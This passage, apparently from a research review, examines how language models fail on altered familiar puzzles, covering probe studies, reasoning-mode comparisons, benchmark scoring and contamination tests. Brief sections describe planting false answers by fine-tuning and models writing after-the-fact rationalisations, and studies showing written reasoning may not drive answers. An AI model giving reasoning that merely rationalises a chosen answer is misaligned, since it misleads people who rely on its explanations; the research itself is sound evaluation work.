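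Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism whose failure more closely resembles missing a change in a familiar problem. Features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, even though the model lacked the fact it needed. The familiar opening of a puzzle might lead the model to give a stored solution in much the same way, but the name experiments do not test that.

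### Probes on matched pairs

Matched pairs allow a more direct test because their prompts differ mainly in the unstated requirement. Li and colleagues' distance sweeps on the car-wash question provide evidence only about answers. In a later paper, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, they trained probes on the activations for the 100 errands in CORE-100 and tested each probe on errands left out of its training.

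To test whether the information affects the answer, they also wrote a version of each prompt that states the requirement outright. They recorded the activations at that version's last token and copied them over the activations at the same point in the ordinary prompt. The table shows how this changed the log-odds of the right answer against the tempting one.

| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
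| Correct answers, requirement applies | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Correct answers, requirement removed | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Probe accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Effect of overwriting, requirement applies | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Effect of overwriting, requirement removed | −0.84 | +0.03 |

The probes were right more often than the models, so Li and colleagues conclude that models fail because their decisions don't use information the models contain.

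Nabi's experiment shows why the probe result is weaker evidence than it looks. People who remove a requirement from a prompt may do so in similar ways, for example by adding that the user only wants to buy something. A probe could learn those phrases even if the model hasn't inferred what they imply. Running a classifier on the words alone would show how much of the probe's 94.5 per cent depends on the model's internal state.

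Li and colleagues also found that the probe's score correlated only weakly with how strongly the model favoured the right answer, at 0.13 in Qwen3-14B and 0.22 in GPT-OSS-20B. They take this as a sign that the models make little use of the information, but whether that follows depends on what counts as the right answer. If it is whichever answer suits each prompt, even a perfect model would show no correlation, because it would favour the right answer equally on both halves of a pair. A clearer measure would be how strongly the model favours the constrained action, such as driving.

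Overwriting the activations in Qwen3-14B multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590. But overwriting replaces everything at that position, including any preference for an answer that the model has already formed, so the effect can't show that the requirement itself made the difference. The small effect on prompts without the requirement is puzzling. Li and colleagues see it as evidence of precision, but if the new activations carried the information that the requirement applied, they should have led the model to wrong answers on those prompts.

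In GPT-OSS-20B, overwriting did almost nothing, which Li and colleagues describe as a textbook case of information that the model holds but does not use. They acknowledge that changing several layers at once might have worked. Timing could also explain the result, because GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model and may not choose between the answers until it has started writing its chain of thought. At the end of the ordinary prompts, its log-odds averaged 0.5 or less, close to no preference. The model can use the fact, since it was right 94 per cent of the time when the prompt stated the requirement outright and it answered in its own words.

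## How written reasoning changes the decision

A chain of thought can help a model use a changed detail, but it can also lead the model to disregard a detail it has already read correctly. On the trivialised puzzles that Malek and colleagues built, the reasoning model o3's performance dropped the least, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In May 2025 Jang and colleagues released ReasoningTrap, a set of altered problems for comparing models with and without long reasoning. Its 84 mathematics problems, called ConditionedMath, are competition questions with an unusual condition added. The researchers started with 90 questions from AIME, an American school competition, and 130 from the hardest level of MATH. GPT-4o-mini generated five altered versions of each question, o4-mini filtered them, and a person checked those that passed. Of the 1,100 versions,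 the researchers kept 34 based on AIME and 50 based on MATH.

The other part, PuzzleTrivial, has 80 trivialised variants of ten well-known puzzles. In one, the task is to measure exactly 3 gallons of water with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons. In another, it is to fit a new car into an infinite car park that is only partly full. Where an edit left several possible answers, the researchers added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution".

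### Counting only the attempts that understood

A model can fail an altered problem because it misread the new condition, or because it read the condition and then ignored it. Jang and colleagues were interested in the second failure, so they had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt. If any part resembled a step of the correct solution, the attempt counted as having understood the conditions. Their main measure is then:

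restricted accuracy = correct attempts that understood ÷ all attempts that understood

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, interprets the conditions correctly in 12 and gets 6 of those 12 right. Its restricted accuracy is 50 per cent, because the measure excludes the other four attempts.

The table compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, its counterpart trained to reason at length.

| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
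|---|---|---|
| AIME problems, restricted accuracy | 59.1% | 49.2% |
| AIME problems, all attempts | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| MATH problems, restricted accuracy | 56.0% | 47.6% |
| MATH problems, all attempts | 40.9% | 34.8% |
| Puzzles, restricted accuracy | 40.9% | 39.1% |
| Puzzles, all attempts | 30.2% | 38.4% |

The margins of error on the two AIME figures in the first row are 7.8 and 6.8 points, so the ranges overlap. On the puzzles, the ranking depends on the measure. QwQ gave more correct answers, so someone who wants the right answer would prefer it, but the restriction discards 27 per cent of the other model's attempts and only 2 per cent of QwQ's.

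The restriction also tends to favour models that write less. Fifteen paragraphs may contain an entire short solution, including its answer, so a correct short solution will almost always pass the check, while a wrong one may fail. For a reasoning model, the first 15 paragraphs are only the start of the solution. Measuring accuracy over all attempts avoids this problem.

### The same model with thinking on and off

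Four of the models could run with or without extended reasoning, so comparing each model's two scores shows the effect of reasoning better than comparing two separately trained models would. These are their scores over all attempts, first with extended reasoning off and then on.

| Model | AIME problems | MATH problems | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% → 30% | 47% → 31% | 68% → 37% |
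| Qwen3-235B | 43% → 21% | 54% → 23% | 65% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% → 46% | 50% → 48% | 66% → 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% → 47% | 36% → 32% | 73% → 53% |

Thinking before answering clearly lowered the scores of both Qwen models on all three sets and of Claude on the puzzles. The other drops are within the margins of error, and Gemini did equally well on the puzzles with or without thinking. So thinking hurt some models from early 2025, but long reasoning doesn't cause this by itself.

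The puzzle results are more trustworthy than the mathematics results, because three of the six mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print have faulty answers. One problem is to find every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) = 2. The answer key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that checked its solutions would answer 3 and be marked wrong. Another key gives 1/36 as the smallest value of an expression that can equal 1/84, and a third problem is to find a least value that does not exist. Six problems are a small sample, but errors like the first would penalise the checking that long reasoning is meant to provide.

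The low scores of o4-mini in the main comparison may partly reflect a low reasoning setting. It got 19 per cent of the AIME problems and 27 per cent of the MATH problems right, which matches its results at the lowest setting. At the highest setting it got 23 and 39 per cent right, so more reasoning helped, at least on the MATH problems.

When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's thinking after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its score on altered AIME problems rose from 30 to 51 per cent, but its score on the original problems fell from 73 to 29 per cent. Many of the conditions added to the altered problems make them easier, so a short chain of thought may be enough to solve them, and a longer one leaves more time to abandon a correct answer.

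### Drifting back to the original

To follow this drift within an attempt, Jang and colleagues split the reasoning into paragraphs and used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to compare each paragraph with two solutions. One was the solution to the original problem and the other the correct solution to the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original:

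contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution ÷ all paragraphs

If 9 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original, the ratio is 45 per cent. Restricted accuracy hardly changed as the ratio rose to about 40 per cent, then fell steeply above that. The researchers take this drop as a sign that the model has become trapped in the wrong line of reasoning.

However, an attempt that ends with the old solution must contain paragraphs that resemble it, so high ratios and wrong answers will occur together even if nothing special happens at 40 per cent. The measure also has to assign every paragraph to one solution or the other, even a remark such as "let me check that again", which belongs to neither. A paragraph that mentions the old method only to reject it will probably count as contaminated.

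In the wrong attempts of reasoning models, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on, while models without long reasoning showed no consistent pattern. The reasoning models may have gradually drifted towards the familiar solution. Or they may have chosen the old method at the start, and the ratio rose because the opening paragraphs mostly restate the question and the later ones carry out the method.

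Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which the reasoning goes wrong:

- **Interpretation overload.** The model tries out several readings of a plain statement. In a variant of the rabbit puzzle that leads to the Fibonacci numbers, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits were temporarily infertile and produced the usual sequence.
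- **Input distrust.** The model blames a typing or translation error, as in the case described earlier where it took "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typo.
- **Partial instruction attention.** The model uses some of the conditions and passes over others. This would cover a problem which stated that z was a positive real number, where models assumed a complex number of modulus 4.

In the rabbit case, the model had plainly read the changed words, so it would have passed a test of whether it detected them. The researchers wrote hints to counter each of the three habits, with uneven results.

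A model can also detect a problem after it has committed itself. The published rates for the impossible everyday tasks built by Wu and colleagues imply that this happened in 7 to 17 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, with the highest rate for DeepSeek R1. It was more common in tasks that contained more numbers.

### Planted hints and planted memories

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning produced the answer or a recalled answer produced the reasoning, which comparing paragraphs can't show. They interfered with the reasoning and the recall separately in 11 open reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer.

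The researchers interfered with the model's reasoning by adding a misleading line to its chain of thought, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B". They interfered with its memory by training it further until it linked the question to a wrong answer. They also did both at once, sometimes with the same wrong answer and sometimes with two different ones.

Each kind of interference changed some answers in every setting, and the two together were more effective when they pointed to the same answer. When they pointed to different answers, R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, followed the hint in about 38 per cent of cases, the planted memory in about 38 per cent, and neither in the rest.

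However, the hint is an odd substitute for reasoning because it gives only a supposed expert's opinion, with no argument. A model might follow it just because it is attributed to an expert. The experiment shows that text in the chain of thought can change the answer, but it doesn't show that the model was relying on its own argument before.

Wang and colleagues also read the reasoning that models wrote after the false training. Before the training, R1-Qwen-7B correctly answered that the Krebs cycle takes place in the mitochondrial matrix. Afterward, it chose the space between the membranes and explained that most of the cycle's steps happen there. The researchers call this post-hoc explanation, meaning an argument made up to fit an answer already chosen. But the question tests recall of a fact, so the model may instead have reasoned to its answer from a false belief.

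A second example is more convincing because the prompt reveals the answer. The question is which right of employees countries protect through "occupational health, safety and environmental regulations". After the false training, R1-Llama-8B wrote that healthy and safe working conditions were a strong candidate, then reasoned that the question might refer to something more recent and chose work-life balance. A model that has recalled the solution to a famous puzzle could explain away a changed detail in the same way.

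Written reasoning sometimes leads the model from the planted answer to the correct one. The researchers stopped the chain of thought after each step and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer. In two of the four cases they print, the planted answer led at first but lost ground until the correct one overtook it. In the other two, the planted answer led throughout.

They also located part of the mechanism in R1-Llama-8B. On mathematics and logic questions where the false training had changed the answer, they took the 5 per cent of attention heads that best predicted the outcome and replaced their activations with those from the unaltered model. This restored the original answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for randomly chosen heads.

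Larger models were swayed less often by both kinds of interference, and all the models were more resistant in mathematics and logic. Models trained by reinforcement learning were more resistant than distilled ones, which learn by imitating another model's output. That comparison is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues put Qwen3-8B in the reinforcement-learning group, while Jang and colleagues describe it as distilled from a larger Qwen3 model. The planted answers were for the exact questions asked, as in the experiments of Du and colleagues, so a stored answer to a merely similar puzzle could have less influence.

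### Deleting the steps

If the written steps matter, removing one should sometimes change the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For Claude Opus 4.6, deleting a sentence changed the answer to a medical question less than 2 per cent of the time. They call such reasoning decorative, but the steps could still matter, because good explanations often make a point more than once, and a solver with three reasons for an answer can still reach it with two.

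A test with film reviews that the researchers wrote themselves is more relevant to altered puzzles. When a review contained a single clue to the reviewer's opinion, deleting a sentence of Claude's reasoning changed its verdict 3 per cent of the time. When the clues conflicted, as when a review praised the story but scorned the acting, the deletion changed the verdict 35 per cent of the time. Altered puzzles also contain conflicting clues, so written reasoning may affect the answer more there than on routine questions.

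Basu and Chakraborty found the strongest dependence on written reasoning in o4-mini, where deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed 88 per cent of verdicts on real reviews. But when they showed o4-mini just one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original verdict only 1.6 per cent of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched about half the time. The model probably failed to give a usable answer in these tests, which would also inflate the 88 per cent figure.

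The paper also compares Grok-4 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, deleting a sentence from the written steps mattered less for reviews (1.4 per cent, against 7.2 with it off) but more for school mathematics (15.7 against 6.5). The paper stresses the first result, but the two together don't show that the reasoning mode makes the written steps matter more or less overall.

### Beginning with "Okay" or "To"

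A model's first word can affect how much it reasons. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, forced three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1 to begin their thinking with a particular word. After "Okay" or "Alright" they usually wrote at length, checked their work and went back over earlier steps. After "To" they tended to go straight to an answer. On four standard mathematics tests, the first word changed accuracy by up to 20 per cent and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

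The largest effect came from sums in an unusual number base, where an opening such as "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60 per cent. These sums resemble altered puzzles, because they look like ordinary arithmetic but one condition changes the answer. For example, take 66 + 50 in base 7, which has no digit above 6. The right-hand column adds up to 6. The left-hand column adds up to eleven, which is one seven and four left over, so the answer is 146.

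When the 8-billion-parameter model chose its own opening for 66 + 50 in base 7, it worked out the 4 and the carried 1 correctly but then answered 116, the base-10 sum. When it had to start with "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10, added them, converted the result back, and checked it by adding directly in base 7. Both methods gave 146. The first attempt had applied the changed base but dropped it at the last step, and a second calculation would have exposed the mismatch.

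More checking can also replace a correctly recalled answer with a wrong one. When asked for the capital of Greece, the smallest model answered Athens when it began with "The". When it began with "Okay", it mentioned Athens several times, went through some partly recalled geography and then answered Thessaloniki. By default, the models reasoned for too long about capitals and too briefly about unusual sums.

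Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which don't explain why some solutions reason directly and others backtrack. They tested the idea with two tiny models and artificial problems. Each problem had two chains of equations that started from the same variable, and only one led to the target variable. The training solutions started on the right chain without giving a reason. The models learned to be very confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong, and listing the equations in a different order could change which chain they chose.

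The trouble went away when each solution began with a line that traced the dependencies back from the target. One of the models then solved 93 per cent of the problems on its first attempt. With that line, the model searches before it chooses, which an altered puzzle also requires. But these are very small models, and the figures of 20 and 60 per cent are the largest differences found, not typical ones.

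### Reasoning modes in newer tests

In two 2026 comparisons described earlier, Grok 4.1 did better on the car-wash question with extended reasoning, and so did Claude Haiku 5.5 on optical illusions. Quick answers tended to be wrong in both cases. Fascendini and colleagues tested models on riddles without extended reasoning, so their results can't show whether it would prevent false alarms or cause more of them.

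Other tests, which used ordinary tasks instead of altered ones, gave results less favourable to written reasoning. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tasks about the letters in words, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt included one worked example. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with and without thinking on four tasks it had nearly mastered. Neither result involves a familiar problem, but they show that extended reasoning doesn't always improve an answer.

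*IndustryCode* (2026) compares errors in Doubao-1.6's programs with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the rate of reasoning errors fell from 11.8 to 0.8 per cent, but the rate of misinterpreting the problem rose from 15.0 to 30.4 per cent, and confusion about the context rose from 1.9 to 29.2 per cent. This pattern would be expected if long reasoning helped a model carry out a method but made it less faithful to the request. However, the results come from one model, and the test included no variants of well-known problems.

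*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports, by contrast, that thinking models recovered from failures at 2.3 to 2.7 times the rate of ordinary models on tests that demand a lot of reasoning. A model that has started on the old solution needs this ability to return to the problem in the prompt. But the thinking and ordinary models were separate models, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

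Reasoning can also change how readily a model gives a particular answer without making it better at telling cases apart. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares models with thinking on and off on four yes-or-no tasks about pictures. Thinking raised accuracy on three tasks and lowered it on the fourth, which asks about symmetrical outlines, though two of the four changes, including the drop, could be due to chance. On the symmetry task, "yes" answers became more reliable despite the drop in accuracy, and the paper suggests that thinking had shifted the models' threshold for answering "yes". Thinking could also shift the threshold for treating a question as a trap, but only a test with both routine questions and traps would reveal this.

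Li and colleagues added a request to think step by step to their matched pairs of everyday errands and measured selectivity again. It changed by +0.009 for GPT-OSS-120B, +0.001 for GPT-5.4, −0.013 for Claude Opus 4.6 and +0.004 for DeepSeek R1, all differences that chance could explain. All four models ran on their default reasoning settings, and R1 writes out its reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so the request had little to add. The result does not show how the same models would do with their reasoning switched off.

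## How to build a test that separates recognition from reasoning

Li and colleagues used matched pairs to test the effect of asking a model to think step by step, because traps alone can't show whether the model has used the constraint. A program that always printed "drive" would score 100 per cent on a test made only of car-wash traps. A useful test also needs routine questions, and a score that counts errors on both traps and routine questions.

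### Scoring both halves of a pair

Let p₁ be the share of trials in which a model chooses the constrained action when the constraint applies, and p₀ the share in which it chooses that action when the constraint is absent. Li and colleagues use two scores:

selectivity = p₁ − p₀

balanced accuracy = (p₁ + (1 − p₀)) ÷ 2 = (1 + selectivity) ÷ 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two halves of the test.

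| | p₁ | p₀ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 | (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 | (1 + 0.82) ÷ 2 = 0.91 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and the program that always prints "drive" both score 100 per cent on traps alone, but the program does no better than chance on pairs.

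The same algebra shows when a test made only of traps is misleading:

accuracy on traps − balanced accuracy = (false alarms − missed changes) ÷ 2

For Claude Opus 4.6 this is (0.18 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.09. Using traps alone scores a model too high if it raises false alarms more often than it misses constraints, and too low if it misses constraints more often.

Selectivity still depends partly on how cautious a model is. In the earlier example of two bell curves, lowering the threshold from the halfway point to the average for routine questions cuts selectivity from 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 to 0.96 − 0.50 = 0.46, so it is best to report both error rates along with the combined score.

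### How people checked CORE-100

CORE-100, the set of matched pairs behind these figures, began as 141 candidate scenarios that Li and colleagues drafted with Claude. They trained 22 people from outside the team to check the scenarios and paid them $35 an hour. Five raters judged each version of a scenario. Each rater picked the better action or answered "both", "neither" or "it depends", and also rated their own confidence and how natural the wording was.

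No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round, so raters couldn't spot the edit by comparing them. Two auditors compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed.

A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the action in each version, the preferred action reversed between the two, and both auditors approved. The researchers fixed this rule before they queried any model. In SaliTrap and the trivialised puzzles, by contrast, a question's chance of inclusion depended on whether models failed it.

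They had wanted an average naturalness of at least 4 out of 5, but no scenario that met the other criteria reached it, so they lowered the minimum to 3. Some of the prompts are therefore a little stilted.

The rejected candidates show how easily a writer can be wrong about everyday facts. One scenario depended on a jewellery shop not replacing watch batteries, but many do. Another depended on household bleach being unsuitable for a swimming pool, but people can use it to chlorinate one.

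### Ten models and the human raters

In July 2026, ten models answered every prompt seven times. Each prompt offered two labelled options, and a program read the choice from the first line of the reply. The last two columns rank the models by p₁ alone and by selectivity.

| Model | p₁ | p₀ | Selectivity (95% interval) | Rank on traps | Rank on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.92) | 2= | 1 |
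| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.89) | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 (0.74 to 0.89) | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.86) | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.80) | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 (0.58 to 0.72) | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.56 to 0.71) | 9 | 8 |
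| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 (0.31 to 0.51) | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | | |

All ten models raised false alarms more often than they missed constraints. Accuracy on the traps alone therefore overstated every model's balanced accuracy, by 4 points (DeepSeek R1) to 11 points (GPT-5.4).

Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to fourth, but the intervals for the top five models overlap heavily, so their exact order could be due to chance. The change in ranking is stronger evidence that the old score was unreliable than that the new order is correct.

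The models' errors were consistent. Judging by its most frequent answer to each version, Claude Opus 4.6 got both versions right in 81 pairs and chose the constrained action both times in the other 19. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B had similar selectivity but a different mix of errors. GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action both times in 29 pairs and missed the constraint in 8. GPT-OSS-120B made the same errors in 19 and 14 pairs, respectively.

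Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, but the human score is inflated because the same ratings were also used to select the scenarios. Four out of five raters had to agree on each version, so human selectivity could not be below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A new group of people would probably score somewhat lower. The two-option format also makes the task narrower than giving advice, where an assistant could ask what the errand is for.

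### A judge with the wrong notes

Many tests use a language model to mark answers and often give this judge a note about what each question tests. Li and colleagues checked the effect of such notes by having GPT-5.4 mark 480 CORE-100 answers that the program had already read. In one condition, the judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. In the other, it also received the constraint from the original version, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, even when the edit had removed that constraint.

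Without the note, the judge agreed with the program on all 480 answers. With the note, it still agreed on all 360 answers to prompts where the constraint applied, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to prompts without the constraint as wrong. If the judge had marked the whole test with the note, even a perfectly selective model would have appeared almost unselective, because the judge would have counted nearly all its correct answers to prompts without the constraint as false alarms.

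HOB's judge had better notes, which stated when the constraint was absent. Even so, the two human markers agreed with the judge on only 75 and 87 per cent of answers to versions without the constraint, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of the other answers. It is safer to have a program read the choice, or to give the judge separate notes for each version.

### Completing a question from memory

Paired scoring shows whether a model's answer follows the changed detail, but not whether the model failed because it had seen the original before. Researchers can check for prior exposure in several ways, most directly by giving the model the start of a question and seeing whether it can write the rest.

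In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem in the MATH-500 test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8 per cent. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6 per cent of the unfinished problems. On 100 problems from a newer test, neither model completed any problem exactly, and Qwen answered only 2 per cent correctly.

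In one published example, the prompt stops after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. The fragment doesn't contain 2²⁴, so the model could hardly have worked this out from the prompt.

A model can also complete a problem correctly because the ending is easy to guess. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested seven open models and accepted any continuation that shared most of its words, in the same order, with the real ending. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed on 31.5 per cent of the problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5 per cent of those with 25 or more.

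Anand also used 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. Many of these end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80 per cent of the text. Given that first 80 per cent, the models completed 8.6 per cent of all the problems exactly, and 6.2 per cent of the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Given 60 per cent or less, they completed none exactly. Easy endings therefore don't explain the 54.6 per cent that Wu and colleagues found.

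Comparing models on the same question helps to filter out lucky guesses. Anand counted a completion as specific to a model only if models from other families typically failed to produce it. When models were given 60 per cent of the text, this rule cut the completion rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6 to 11.4 per cent, and left no model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family above 1.6 per cent.

A model's failure to complete a question is weak evidence that it never saw the question. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, yet the new model exactly completed only 2.6 per cent of MATH-500 questions. It may still benefit from its predecessor's exposure to the problems without being able to recite them. Anand regards the result as consistent with hidden exposure, but not as proof of it.

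Even a long exact completion doesn't prove that the training data contained that exact text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected passages that the models could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages, because near copies remained or the text followed a pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

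Whether a model saw exact copies of a question matters a great deal to anyone accusing a developer of training on a test. It matters less for altered puzzles, because a hundred retellings of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle can teach a model the usual answer just as well. The riddle memory test also showed that a model can recite a question and still answer its altered version correctly, so showing that a model saw the original doesn't prove that recall caused an error.

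### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model can't have memorised a question that appeared after its developers collected the training data, so researchers often compare its scores on questions from before and after that date. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) made this comparison for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using programming problems from two websites. On problems published before the training cutoff of September 2021, the models did better if the problem also appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. On later problems, there was no significant link between appearing on GitHub and the models' performance.

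The loss of the link with GitHub after the cutoff is more convincing than a drop in scores alone. Newer problems may just be harder, but extra difficulty would not obviously remove the link. A smaller sample could hide it, though, and one of the two websites had only 73 problems from after the cutoff.

Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, drew a much stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. They gave GPT-4o 1,191 problems from the practice site LeetCode and found that it did worse on newer problems of medium and high difficulty. They concluded that its ability came from memorisation instead of reasoning. But they relied on the order in which LeetCode added the problems and did not compare problems from before and after a cutoff. The site's three difficulty labels are also broad, so its "hard" problems may have become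 harder over the years.

Jo and colleagues added a second test, in which GPT-4o replaced one important word in each problem with a synonym. They used only the 750 problems that GPT-4o had already solved, so its accuracy started at 100 per cent and could only fall. With the new wording, it fell to 93 per cent. Running the original wording a second time would have shown how many of those failures were due to chance.

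The way researchers write the questions can affect whether models score lower on problems from after their training cutoffs. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months and used o4-mini to turn their theorems into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models did no worse on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average scored 2.2 points higher.

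The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. This time, the three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. Three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on similar questions made from an earlier collection of papers. Zhang and colleagues also report that rewriting the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, an existing test, removed the drop that other researchers had found.

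These drops are small, especially for o4-mini, but they fit the idea that exposure helps a model most when the question repeats the wording it saw. If scores don't drop after the cutoff, the model may still have seen the source, but seeing it may not have helped with those questions.

### Disguising the text

Another method keeps the logic of a problem but makes the text unrecognisable. A model that reasons from the prompt should still be able to solve it. The football version of the chameleon puzzle did this for easy logic, and two other tests do it for hard problems.

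*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems about unfamiliar languages by replacing the foreign language's letters throughout each problem. The replacements had to preserve the patterns being tested, which often depend on the letters. For example, the Turkish suffix for "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u. Swapping letters at random would break that rule, so the researchers kept such vowels in their pairs and exchanged whole pairs. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still worked.

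The leading models scored about 59 per cent on the original problems, but none scored above 48 per cent on the disguised ones. Some of that drop probably comes from the difficulty of working with strange strings of letters, not from a loss of recall. To measure this, the researchers randomly gave 172 people either the original or the disguised version of six easier problems. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised version. On the same six problems, the models scored 8.6 points lower on average, but the reasoning models scored only 5.8 points lower. At least on easier problems, the disguise lowered reasoning models' scores about as much as people's.

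Splitting the words into single letters did not help one older model, which is some evidence that unusual tokens don't cause the drop. But that model scored below 9 per cent in every condition, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

A better check removed the translated examples that a solver needs. GPT-4o still answered 8 per cent of the original questions correctly, but only 2 per cent of the disguised ones. For instance, GPT-4o could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh because it already knew Welsh, not because it remembered the test question.

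To separate memory of the problems from knowledge of the languages, Khouja and colleagues used five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet published online. The models could not have memorised these, but disguising them lowered scores about as much as disguising the older problems did. Much of the drop on the older problems may therefore come from the models no longer being able to use what they know about the languages. Disguising a problem removes both kinds of help, so a test also needs unpublished problems to show which one the model was using.

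Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, found clearer signs of a stored solution. They used two famous logic puzzles, the Zebra and Einstein puzzles. The solver must work out each of five neighbours' house colour, pet, drink and so on, and enter the answers in a five-by-five grid. They replaced between one and all five of these categories with new ones, such as hobbies in place of drinks, without changing the logic of the clues.

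GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly. When all five categories were new, they got about 20 per cent of the cells right, the score expected from placing the items in each row at random. DeepSeek R1 continued to do well until more than two categories had changed.

When R1 got a puzzle with some new categories partly right, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the new ones. The clues link the rows, so a solver working from the clues would probably make errors in both kinds of row. R1 had probably recalled the old grid and struggled where it no longer fitted.

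Beyer and Reed also tested open models on newly generated puzzles. The models did about as well on these as on disguised puzzles of the same size, which suggests the disguise removed the advantage of familiarity without making the puzzles unusually hard. But the study covers only two famous puzzles, with three versions of each kind of disguise. Its models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show how current models would do.

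### Replacing real facts with invented ones

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to questions about a text. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten new versions of each introduction by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the new texts coherent, so if the original mentioned fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers also had to add up.

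In September 2026 they reported results for nine models, six of which appear here. For reasoning questions about the invented texts, the last column shows what share of the models' wrong answers repeated the real fact.

| Model | Real facts | Invented facts | Drop in points | Wrong answers that gave the real fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
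| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 | 1.1% |
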